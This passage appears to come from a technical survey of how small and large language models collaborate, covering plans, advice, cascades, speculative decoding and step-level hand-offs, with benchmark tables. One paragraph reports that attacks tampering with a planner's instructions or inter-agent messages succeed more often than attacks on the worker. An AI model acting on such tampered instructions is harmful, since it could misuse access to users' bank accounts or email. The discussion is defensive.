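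Advice is also a second choice when the developer can train the worker itself. Asawa and colleagues compared the two on Kalamang, using a 7-billion-parameter worker that scored 31.2 without advice. Training a 3-billion-parameter adviser raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from training the worker directly, which raised it to 42.4. But training an adviser leaves the worker's parameters unchanged, so the worker can't lose other skills. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same when it received advice from advisers trained for other tasks.

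## When does a small model's plan make a large model worse?

An adviser trained on its worker's results can help a much larger model, but an untrained one can make that model worse, as it did in the tax experiment. Plans from small models carry the same risk, because a large model may follow a bad plan to a wrong answer it would have avoided without the plan.

### Planners of three sizes

In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three models write plans for one another on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The models were GPT-4o mini, which was the largest, and versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. One model read a problem and wrote one or two sentences on how to solve it, then another read the problem and the plan and wrote the solution. None of the models had extra training for this.

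In one published example, a person has seven bags with equal numbers of coins, finds another bag holding 53 coins, and shares all the coins equally among the eight bags. The total is more than 200, and the question asks for the smallest number of coins the person could have had at first. Without a plan, the worker treated each bag's final number of coins as its original number, which leads to 371. With a plan stating that the total must be divisible by 8 and greater than 200, the worker found the right answer, 203. But if a small guide's plan contained the same error, a large model that would have answered 203 alone might answer 371.

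The table shows how many of the 500 problems each worker solved with each planner:

| Planner (worker's accuracy, %) | GPT-4o mini as worker | Llama 3B as worker | Llama 1B as worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 73.8 | 42.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 53.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3B | 70.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 1B | 69.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o mini did slightly better with its own plans, but plans from the two small models lowered its score by 3.2 and 4.2 percentage points, or 16 and 21 problems. GPT-4o mini's plans raised the scores of both small models by 10 to 11 points. The 1-billion-parameter model's plans lowered every model's score, including its own.

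According to the paper's discussion, the 3-billion-parameter planner raised the smallest model to 36.4%, but the table shows that score for GPT-4o mini's plans. The 3-billion-parameter planner raised the smallest model only from 25.2% to 26.0%, or four problems, despite being three times its size. This weakens the paper's conclusion that larger planners help smaller workers, and suggests that a planner also needs a certain level of skill at the task.

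With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the losses for GPT-4o mini could be partly due to chance. The 3-billion-parameter worker also lost 5.2 and 10.0 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### How often does a plan have to be right?

Some simple arithmetic of our own shows when a plan is worth having. Suppose a plan is right with probability g. A right plan raises the worker's chance of success by u percentage points, and a wrong plan lowers it by d points. On average, the plan helps only if:

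g × u > (1 − g) × d

A small model's plans help on average only if g, the share of its plans that are right, is greater than d / (u + d), where u is the number of points a right plan adds and d is the number a wrong plan takes away. If a right plan adds 10 points and a wrong one takes away 30, g must be above 75%. A guide that is right 80% of the time would then add 2 points on average, and one that is right 70% of the time would take away 2.

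The condition is harder to meet when the worker is strong. If a worker succeeds 90% of the time, a right plan can add at most 10 points, while a wrong one could take away up to 90. For a worker that succeeds 25% of the time, those limits are 75 and 25. Strong workers don't usually lose that much, perhaps because they detect some of the mistakes. The 1-billion-parameter model's plans lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 4.2 points and the weaker 3-billion-parameter model's score by 10.0.

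It is often hard to say whether a plan is "right", but a developer can run the worker with and without plans and count what changes. Let a be the worker's accuracy alone, f the share of its wrong answers that the plans fix, and b the share of its right answers that they break. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) reports these shares for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model like the one that chose tools in DiG-Plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem. In Countdown, one of the tests, the model must reach a target number by combining three others with arithmetic.

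| Test | Worker alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.6% | 71.4% | 7.7% | +11.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 35.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | +6.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1% | 28.0% | 55.1% | +12.1 |

On Countdown, the plans turned more than half of the worker's right answers wrong but still helped overall, because the worker got few answers right without them. We calculate that plans that turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right at the same rates would harm any worker strong enough to solve more than about 34% of the puzzles alone.

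### A better problem-solver can still write harmful plans

St Sauver also changed the planner and kept LLaDA-8B as the worker:

| Planner (worker's accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 75.6 | 35.8 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8 | 30.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 31.6 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 | 34.4 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2 | 41.8 | 31.2 |

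Plans from both Llama models lowered the worker's score on every test, even though one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was better at maths than the worker. By itself, Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.0% of the GSM8K problems and 43.0% of the MATH-500 problems, while the worker, LLaDA-8B, solved 75.6% and 35.8%.

One possible reason is that a model solving a problem can change its approach when a calculation goes wrong, but a model writing a short plan has to choose a method before it has calculated anything. The large model then starts with that method.

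The wrong method also seems to be the most harmful error in a plan. St Sauver altered the Sonnet plans for GSM8K in several ways. Plans with the right method but wrong numbers lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with no plan. Plans written for a different problem lowered it by 4.6 points, and plans with a plausible but wrong method lowered it by 16.3. The unaltered plans raised it by 11.3 points. If we treat these last two figures as d and u, a guide would have to choose the right method at least 59% of the time to be useful. This estimate is rough because some of the unaltered plans were wrong too.

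The worker rarely overrode bad plans. In 169 failures that St Sauver examined by hand, the worker never ignored its plan. In 100 of them, the plan was sound but the worker carried it out incorrectly, and in 27 the plan misled the worker.

A diffusion model may depend on plans more than an ordinary language model. On GSM8K, Sonnet's plans raised the score of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, by 11.6 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by only 5.7. On MATH-500, Haiku's plans lowered LLaDA-8B's score by 1.4 points and raised Llama's by 5.2. The planner comparison covers only LLaDA-8B as the worker, and only the 3-billion-parameter planner was smaller than it. Most of the experiments were run only once.

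### A weak planner can hold back a whole job

A planner's weaknesses can do more damage in longer jobs than in a maths problem, because it writes instructions repeatedly instead of once. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PEAR* with 84 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, such as changing a monthly rent payment. The planner could look at the account or calendar but not change anything. It divided the request into subtasks, which the worker carried out with software tools. The planner then saw the results and could plan again.

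| Planner | Worker | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 nano | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% |

The two GPT models completed more tasks when the larger one planned. With GPT-5 mini planning and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 nano doing the work, they completed 71.8% of the tasks. When they swapped roles, they completed 48.7%.

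Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner limits the whole system and a stronger worker cannot make up for it. Their results for the GPT models support this, but the Gemini results are more mixed because a weak worker also lowered performance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner, the pair completed 69.0% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the worker and 48.6% with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

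For the Claude and DeepSeek models, the choice of planner made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 planning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed 78.1% of the tasks, and the reverse arrangement completed 75.0%, so a planner weaker than its worker is not always a problem. The large losses came from planners that were poor at this kind of job, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers did not test those planners with the strongest workers, such as GPT-5, so the results don't show how well a frontier worker could make up for a bad plan.

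A planner also needs a record of earlier steps. In a separate test that allowed more rounds of planning, GPT-5 directing GPT-5 mini completed 86.6% of tasks when only the planner had this record, and 69.5% when neither model did. Giving the worker a record too made no clear difference (85.2%). A small planner that can handle only short texts may therefore lose track of a long task, even if each of its plans is sensible.

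Dong and colleagues also tested attacks that tamper with the models' instructions or the messages between them. Attacks on the planner usually succeeded more often than attacks on the worker. They think this is because a corrupted plan affects every subtask that follows. A small guide running on a poorly protected office computer could therefore let an attacker misdirect a large worker that has access to bank accounts or email. The developer should protect the guide at least as carefully as the worker.

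### Plans that the program cannot read

Some plans do harm because of their format. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, studied CrewAI, a popular software package for building teams of AI agents. CrewAI can ask a model for a plan in a fixed structure and add the plan to the task. They compared this with a plan in ordinary prose and with no plan. The same model always wrote the plan and answered the question.

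| Model and test (accuracy, %) | No plan | Fixed-format plan | Prose plan | Fixed-format outputs the program couldn't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 13.0 | 3.4 | 28.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 7B, CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | 69.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 100 MATH problems | 80.0 | 48.0 | 76.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 100 MATH problems | 86.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 0 |
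| Claude Opus 5, 100 MATH problems | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |

For the weaker models, most of the loss came from broken formatting. With the fixed format, the program could not parse 84.7% of Qwen 7B's outputs on GSM8K, so the model could hardly have scored above about 15%, however good its reasoning was. When Qwen wrote its plans in prose, the format caused no parsing problems, and the model scored more than twice as high as it did without a plan.

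Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the losses below the frontier to formatting, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. It followed the format every time and still lost 26 points on MATH and 13.5 on GSM8K. Planning in prose also lowered its GSM8K score by 16 points. Some models that are good at answering directly do worse when they have to plan first, even if they write the plan themselves.

The strongest models gained nothing from either kind of plan. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same with and without a plan, but took 9 to 15 times as long with CrewAI's fixed format. This fits the condition above, because a plan can add almost nothing when the worker already gets 95% right. Many current models also plan during their hidden reasoning, so they may not need a separate plan for short questions.

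One model played both roles in these tests, so they measure the effects of planning and of the plan's format, but not the effect of a gap in ability between guide and worker. They still suggest that a small guide should write in prose if the only reader is another language model. An orchestrator can't do this if its plan feeds directly into a program, but its developer can check the format automatically or train the model to follow it, as in the orchestrators described earlier.

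### Good-looking plans are not always useful

A cautious developer might read a guide's plans, or have another model score them, before trusting them with a real job. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that such scores barely predict success. They tested agents on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home, and had Gemma 4 26B score each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the task. The same model again planned and did the work, but the program carried out the plans in different ways. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

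| How the program used the plan | Average plan score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the prompt and let the worker act freely | 2.84 | 48% |
| Followed it from start to finish without changes | 2.75 | 55% |
| Revised it after each step | 2.84 | 64% |
| Gave each subgoal to a separate worker | 2.72 | 85% |
| Tried several plans and kept the best attempt | 2.53 | 91% |

Plans with the same average score led to success in 48% or 64% of tasks, depending on how the program used them. The method with the lowest plan score completed the most tasks. Its extra attempts gave it an advantage, but it still beat the best of three attempts without plans by 12 to 38 points, depending on the model.

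Within each method, the correlation between a plan's score and success on that task was never stronger than 0.18, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. But the test used only one AI judge and one set of tasks, and most average scores were above 2.4 out of 3. When nearly all the plans score high, the scores can't do much to separate successes from failures. Scores from a judge that spotted bad plans more reliably might correlate more strongly with success. The quality scores in the LM-Guided Chain-of-Thought experiment had the same weakness.

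A plan's score can also fail to predict success because the worker doesn't follow the plan. Oota and colleagues checked whether workers completed a plan's steps in order when the plan was in their prompt and they could act freely. On three of the four sets of tasks, they did so only 12% to 45% of the time. In ALFWorld, workers followed four- or five-step plans 37% to 50% of the time, and six- or seven-step plans 5% to 21% of the time. These rates come from an automatic check that agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed only modestly with each other.

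A large model may drop a small model's plan and do the job its own way. This could help when the plan is bad, but it also means that a good plan may have little effect after the first few steps.

Testing a guide on real tasks is better than judging it by reading its plans. The developer can run the worker on the same tasks with and without the guide and compare the results task by task. If the guide turned 30 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures across 500 tasks, that would be fairly good evidence that it helps. If the counts were 20 and 15, the difference could easily be chance.

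### Let the large model write the plan

The simplest remedy is to have the large model write the plan and the small model carry it out. In the MATH-500 experiment, plans from GPT-4o mini raised both small models' scores by at least 10 points. A one- or two-sentence plan from a large model also costs little.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a cascade called COPE, short for Collaborative Planning and Execution. The small model runs on the user's own hardware. For maths problems, the cascade works in three stages:

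1. The small model writes eight one-sentence goals for the problem and solves the problem once with each. If enough of the eight answers agree, the system accepts the most common one. The threshold is 75%.
2. Otherwise, the large model writes a short guideline on how to solve the problem. The small model tries another eight times, using this guideline and one of its own goals from the first stage. The threshold is now 50%.
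3. If the answers still disagree too much, the large model solves the problem itself, using the guideline it has already written.

The small model influences the large model only through the agreement among its answers, which the system uses to decide whether to call the large model and how much work to give it. The large model never reads anything the small model writes, so a bad plan cannot mislead it.

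The table compares COPE with the large model alone. The small model was EXAONE 3.5, with 2.4 billion parameters. The cost is what the user pays for the large model per million problems.

| Test and large model | Accuracy, large model alone | Accuracy, COPE | Cost, large model alone | Cost, COPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 75.2% | 75.8% | $5,025 | $2,766 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 74.4% | $355 | $212 |
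| MBPP (short programs), GPT-4o | 64.0% | 66.4% | $4,889 | $1,279 |

With GPT-4o as the large model, COPE cost 45% less than GPT-4o alone on maths and 74% less on programming. The programming version accepts an answer if it passes the task's tests, which are a more reliable signal than agreement. The differences in accuracy on maths are too small to show that COPE is better than the large model alone, and Lee and colleagues claim only that it is about as good. With a weaker small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, COPE matched GPT-4o's 75.2% accuracy on maths but saved only 26%, because more problems needed the large model.

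When the researchers removed the plans from the cascade, with GPT-4o mini as the large model, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.2% and the cost rose from $212 to $265 per million problems. But the plans were not enough without the rest of the cascade. When GPT-4o mini only planned and the small model always gave the answer, accuracy was 56.8%. The small model scored 65.2% without a plan when the system took the most common of several answers.

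Stopping after the second stage was a cheaper compromise, in which the large model wrote plans for the harder problems but did not solve any itself. Accuracy was 71.8%, two points below GPT-4o mini alone, and the cost was $50 per million problems, a saving of 86%.

In the GPT-4o mini test, 204 of the 500 problems ended at the first stage, 150 at the second and 146 at the third. Problems that reached the third stage cost about 25% more than they would have if sent straight to the large model, because the user had also paid for a guideline. The average time per problem rose from 1.3 seconds to 3.0. The listed costs also leave out the small model's work, which can amount to 16 solutions per problem. This may not matter to a user who already owns a suitable computer, but for someone who has to rent one, the rent is an additional cost.

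Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. On average, the system accepted answers to 219 problems at the first stage, and about nine of those answers were wrong. That error rate is low, but the user would have no warning about the wrong answers.

### Give the small model a safer job

When the small model has to be the guide, the developer can reduce the damage from bad guidance by asking it for less. In another test by Lee and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model planned for itself. It solved 25.2% of the MATH-500 problems with no plan, 23.2% with its own guideline on how to solve them, and 30.2% when it wrote only a sentence stating what the problem was asking for.

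One published example asks how many whole numbers divide an expression that simplifies to 2ab, where a and b are different primes. Without a plan, EXAONE treated ab as a single prime and counted four divisors. With a goal that mentioned the number of distinct divisors and the fact that a and b are different primes, it found all eight.

A goal leaves the choice of method to the worker, and a wrong method did by far the most damage in St Sauver's tests. Goals are therefore a promising way for small models to guide large ones. But in this experiment the small model used its own goal, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether a small model's goals help a larger one. A large model probably understands the question already, so it may gain very little.

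A short plan can do more harm than a longer one. When St Sauver limited Sonnet's Countdown plans to 25 or 50 tokens, the worker's score fell by about 2 points, while plans of 100 tokens raised it by 12. The short plans may have narrowed the worker's search without giving enough detail to lead it to an answer. On GSM8K, even 25-token plans helped.

The guide can instead comment on the large model's first attempt, as in the tax experiment. The large model can then keep its answer if the comment is unconvincing. This design can still do harm, as it did with the untrained tax adviser.

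The comment can be expensive if the large model has to write it. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check EXAONE's solutions instead of planning them. This scored 52.2% and cost $769 per million problems, more than twice the cost of having GPT-4o mini solve them all.

The remedy with the strongest evidence is training the guide on the worker's results, which made the tax adviser useful. It can improve every part of the condition above, because the guide learns to be right more often and to write plans that this worker can follow. COPE and PEAR told ordinary small models to plan without this training, so the failures they report don't show how well the same models could plan after training.

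## How can small and large models share one line of reasoning?

When one model writes a plan before another starts work, one mistake in the plan can spoil the whole answer. The two models can instead take turns writing a single answer. The smaller model can then write most of it, and the larger one can take over where it makes the most difference, but deciding when to switch is hard.

### Drafting words for the large model to check

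The best-known way to share the writing is speculative decoding, which *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced to save time. A large model normally writes one token per pass through its parameters, and fetching those parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the computer has spare capacity, checking five tokens in one pass takes about as long as writing one.

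Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time:

1. The small model writes four tokens, and the program records the probability q that the small model gave each one.
2. The large model reads all four in a single pass, which yields its own probability p for each.
3. Working from left to right, the program keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q). It therefore always keeps a token that the large model rates at least as likely as the small model does.
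4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token. In this draw, a word's chance is proportional to p − q, and words with a negative p − q have no chance.
5. If the program keeps all four tokens, the same pass supplies a fifth from the large model.

Each pass therefore produces between one and five tokens, so the large model never needs more passes than it would alone.

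### Why the draft leaves the content alone

In the earlier example of a clinic's letters, the large model preferred "physician" (60% to 40%) and the small model preferred "doctor" (90% to 10%). With speculative decoding, the next word comes out like this:

| | Physician | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Small model drafts the word | 10% | 90% |
| Program keeps the word if drafted | 100% | 44% |
| Drafted and kept | 10% | 40% |
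| Drawn after a rejection | 50% | 0% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

The totals exactly match the large model's own probabilities, and this holds in general. For a word with probability q under the small model and p under the large one, the chance that the small model drafts it and the program keeps it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals the smaller of p and q. The replacement draw adds p minus that amount, so the total is always p.

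The proof holds for any small model, even one that picks words at random, so the small model's preference for "doctor" doesn't affect the wording of the letter. A bad draft can waste time but can't make the answer worse, whereas a bad plan can.

### How much time a draft saves

Let α be the average chance that the program keeps a drafted token, and γ the number of tokens in a draft. A pass always gives one token. It gives a second if the program keeps the first drafted token, a third if it keeps the first two, and so on. If the chance is the same for every token, the expected number per pass is:

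1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, each pass yields an average of about 3.4 tokens (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41), so the large model needs about 30% as many passes as it would alone.

The small model's drafting also takes time. If it writes one token in a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by (1 + γc). With c = 0.05, the example gives a speedup of 3.36 / 1.2 = 2.8.

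Leviathan and colleagues tested three drafting models with T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, on English-to-German translation. The drafts were seven tokens long, and the models always chose the most likely token.

| Drafting model | Parameters | Tokens kept | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | 75% | 3.2 times | 3.4 times |
| T5-base | 250 million | 80% | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
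| T5-large | 800 million | 82% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |

The largest drafter made the most accurate guesses but saved the least time because it was slow. When the models chose words at random according to their probabilities, the smallest drafter's speedup fell to 2.6 times. Even a simple table of which word tends to follow which made translation 1.25 times as fast, with 20% of its guesses accepted.

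Speculative decoding saves time but requires more calculation. In the four-token example, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 49% more calculation than generating them one at a time. The method therefore doesn't help on a computer that is already fully busy.

Longer drafts soon stop helping much. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* that the chance of a whole draft being right falls exponentially with its length. If α, the chance that each draft token is right, is 0.8, a 4-token draft is entirely right 41% of the time and a 20-token draft about 1% of the time. However long the draft, a pass yields at most 1 / (1 − α) tokens on average, which is five in this case.

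### Drafting whole steps

This limit exists because the method must reproduce the large model's exact distribution of words. "So the total is 12" and "That makes 12 altogether" mean the same thing in a solution, but a word-by-word check may reject one in favour of the other. *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that reasoning tolerates approximation. The small model writes a whole step of reasoning, and the large model scores it from 0 to 9. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 7, the step stays. Otherwise, the large model writes the step itself.

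The mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because the large model accepts steps it wouldn't have written. The final answer can be better or worse than what the large model would produce alone, so researchers have to measure accuracy as well as speed. *SSR* (2025) reports that SpecReason was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as the large model alone, with accuracy up to 9.9% higher.

However, the large model is a poor judge of these steps. *TrigReason* (2026) found that the large model rejected 50.1% to 80.9% of the small model's correct steps on competition maths problems. The small model had often just phrased a step differently or taken another route.

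Each unnecessary rejection wastes the draft and the time spent judging it. Suppose the large model takes 10 seconds to write a step, the small model takes 1 second, and scoring takes half a second. If the large model accepts 90% of steps, the average step takes 2.5 seconds, a fourfold speedup. If it accepts 50%, the average is 6.5 seconds, and if it accepts 20%, the average is 9.5 seconds, which saves almost nothing. Lowering the acceptance threshold would save more time but let more bad steps through.

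Fu, Ge and colleagues combined drafting by step with drafting by token and reached a speedup of up to 2.1 times. They check whether two steps mean the same thing. They acknowledge that the more accurate checks are slower, and that splitting the text into steps at every blank line is crude.

### RelayLLM: the small model decides when to ask

A large model that judges every step has to read all of the reasoning. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the small model decide when to use the large one. The small model reasons by itself and can write a command to have the large model generate a certain number of tokens.

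When the command appears, the program pauses the small model and sends the large model the question and the text so far, with the command removed. The large model continues the text for the requested number of tokens, or fewer if it reaches the end of the answer. The small model then continues from the extended text. Its commands stay in its own context, so it has a record of when it called the large model.

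The small models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the large one was Qwen3-8B, all with their long reasoning mode switched off. Many other studies use an 8-billion-parameter model as the small one, so the gap in ability was modest.

An untrained model wouldn't write the command, so training began with a warm-up. Huang and colleagues collected the small model's answers, inserted commands at random places, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The requested lengths ranged from one token to thousands. The text after each command was still the small model's own, so the warm-up taught it the command format but not when help was useful.

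The second stage used GRPO with eight attempts per question. The researchers first discarded questions that the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong in more than half of ten tries, since calling it would rarely help. The reward then depended on how the whole group of attempts had done:

- If at least one attempt succeeded without help, an unaided success earned 1.5. A success with help earned 1 minus the share of tokens that the large model wrote, and a wrong answer earned nothing.
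- If only attempts with help succeeded, they earned the same as before, and attempts that hadn't called the large model lost 1 point.
- If every attempt failed, those that had called the large model earned a small reward, equal to its share of the tokens.

The last reward may be only 0.01, but GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, so even that strongly encourages asking for help when every other attempt in the group earns zero.

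### What one per cent of the tokens bought

Huang and colleagues trained on maths and tested on six sets of maths problems. One of the methods they compared, CITER, uses a separate small network to decide which model writes each token.

| System | Average accuracy, 0.6B model | Average accuracy, 1.7B model | Large model's share of tokens (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no further training | 27.2% | 42.5% | – |
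| Small model trained with ordinary GRPO | 29.9% | 44.1% | – |
| CITER | 30.8% | 46.8% | 1.34% |
| RelayLLM | 33.0% | 49.5% | 1.07% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 54.1% | 54.1% | 100% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model closed 60% of the gap to the large model, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model closed only 22%. A small model apparently needs a certain level of skill to benefit much from occasional help.

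Calling the large model also helped outside maths. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% with RelayLLM and 49.8% with ordinary GRPO, while the large model scored 66.5%.

To see how much of the gain came from the calls, Huang and colleagues forbade them during a test. The average was 44.2%, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO, so the calls seem to be worth about 5 points. But the trained model also did better with a helper weaker than itself than with none. The researchers suggest that it had adapted to having outside help. If so, forbidding calls understates how well the model could do alone, and some of the 5 points don't come from the large model's superior ability.

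The model also depended on its particular helper. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter helper with a 14-billion-parameter one slightly lowered accuracy. The tax adviser described earlier adapted better to new workers, perhaps because advice in a prompt is easier to use than a sudden switch between models in the middle of a sentence.

The researchers also changed parts of the method for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

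| Version | Accuracy | Large model's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.5% | 1.07% |
| No removal of questions too hard for the large model | 48.8% | 3.30% |
| No bonus for succeeding alone | 49.3% | 4.10% |
| No reward for calling when every attempt fails | 47.6% | 0.65% |
| Always asks for 20 tokens | 49.4% | 1.32% |
| Always asks for 500 tokens | 51.2% | 5.37% |

The bonus for succeeding alone cut the use of the large model to about a quarter with no loss of accuracy. Letting the small model choose each request's length mattered less, since asking for 20 tokens every time worked nearly as well. Asking for 500 was the most accurate option, and users who care more about accuracy than token use might prefer it, since the large model would still write only about a twentieth of the text.

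The paper's headline saving of 98.2% compares RelayLLM with a random mix of the two models, which would need to give the large model about 60% of the work, instead of 1.07%, to reach the same accuracy. The saving counts only the tokens the large model writes, not the question and earlier text it also has to read.

At the invented prices used earlier, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a 2,000-token answer from the large model costs 5 cents to write. If a small model writes the answer instead and the large model adds only 20 tokens halfway through, writing those tokens costs 0.05 cents, but reading the 1,000 tokens before them costs 0.5 cents. The saving is still about 89%, before counting the small model's own cost, but reading accounts for about 91% of the large model's bill.

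### A fixed list of words as the signal

RelayLLM needs training for each small model. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Speculative Thinking* with a program that watches for certain words. They noticed that reasoning models often start a new paragraph with "wait" or "alternatively" when they reconsider, and that small models do this more often in wrong answers. In those answers, the small models seem to reconsider repeatedly without making progress.

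The program therefore lets the small model write one sentence after each paragraph break. If the sentence contains a word of doubt or agreement, the large model takes over for a set number of tokens. Words such as "double-check" also trigger a takeover. If the small model writes words of doubt too many times, the program inserts a sentence suggesting a search for wrong steps and has the large model continue from there.

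A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on all four tests when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 17% to 21% of the tokens. Its score rose from 83.2% to 89.4% on MATH-500, and its answers became 16% shorter. On GPQA's science questions, its score rose from 33.8% to 41.9%, still far below the large model's 61.6%. Its 5-point gain on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, amounts to two questions. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 92.8% of MATH-500 gained almost nothing.

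### Scoring each step

*Guiding Reasoning in Small Language Models with LLM Assistance* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a system that scores each reasoning step the small model writes. If the score falls below a threshold, the large model replaces that step, and the small model continues from the replacement. The score comes either from a model trained to judge reasoning or from the small model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens in the step.

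The experiments paired models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with models of 7 to 8 billion. The abstract reports up to 98.9% of the large model's accuracy on MATH-500 and up to 90% fewer large-model tokens. The token saving came from beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best at each step. Writing many complete solutions and choosing among them was more accurate, but used about as many large-model tokens as running the large model alone.

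The trained judge had 8 billion parameters, as many as the large model or slightly more, and read every step. The token counts don't include this work. Using the small model's own confidence as the score avoids the extra model, but was less accurate when the system tried many solutions.

The large model most often replaced the first step, which usually sets the solution's method. This fits St Sauver's finding that a wrong method is the most damaging error in a plan.

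### Comparing the models at random points

As the small model writes, *MentorCollab* compares its next word with the large model's at a random 25% of positions, rather than trying to predict where help is needed. If the words differ, both models write 16 tokens, and a verifier chooses which continuation to keep. The verifier is either a small trained network or the small model itself, which sees the continuations without labels showing which model wrote each one.

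When results were averaged over the large models tested, the method improved 12 of 15 combinations of small model and subject, and the average gain was 3.0 points. About 18% of the final tokens came from the large model.

The main tests limited every answer to 512 tokens, which suits small models with short solutions and cripples large ones that reason at length. Qwen3-32B scored 3.2% on MATH because it ran out of space. This table shows what happened with a 1.7-billion-parameter partner as the limit rose, using the better of the two verifiers for the first row:

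| Token limit (MATH accuracy) | Small model | 32B model | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40.0% | 3.2% | 45.0% |
| 1,024 | 43.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% |
| 2,048 | 45.4% | 49.4% | 51.4% |

With 2,048 tokens, the pair beat the large model by only 2 points. For another pair, Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model, *MentorCollab* scored 45.4%, while a simpler method that switches models whenever the small one is unsure scored 56.2%. *MentorCollab* is most useful when answers have to be short.

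Interruptions sometimes reduced accuracy. On commonsense puzzles, Llama 3.2 3B scored 53.1% alone and between 38.2% and 50.2% with help. Without a verifier, a strong small model also became much less accurate on maths as interruptions became more frequent.

### The large model starts and the small one finishes

In *Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the large model goes first, writing notes about the goal, the plan, the relevant facts and the first calculations. It writes them in up to three stages, which bring their total length to about 100, 500 and then 1,000 tokens. After each stage, the small model reads the notes, and a trained classifier uses the small model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether that model can now solve the problem. If the classifier predicts that it can, the large model stops and the small model completes the reasoning.

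The table shows results on 5,000 MATH problems with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters:

| System | Accuracy | Calculations per problem (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B alone | 77.1% | 38 |
| 32B alone | 80.9% | 168 |
| 32B alone, with a limit on its reasoning | 82.2% | 109 |
| 7B with 1,000 tokens of notes every time | 83.2% | 105 |
| *Tandem* | 83.5% | 100 |

*Tandem* was 2.6 points more accurate than the large model with 59% of the computation, and in a timed test on 100 problems it took 12.6 seconds per problem instead of 22.7. But limiting the large model's reasoning gave half of that accuracy gain without any small model. The classifier that chose when to hand over also added little, since always giving the full notes was nearly as accurate and took only 5% more computation. Sharing the work seems to have helped more than choosing carefully when to hand over.

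On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Tandem* solved 85.4%, compared with 65.2% for the small model and 89.0% for the large one. The classifier was trained only on maths, so the method can transfer to other work.

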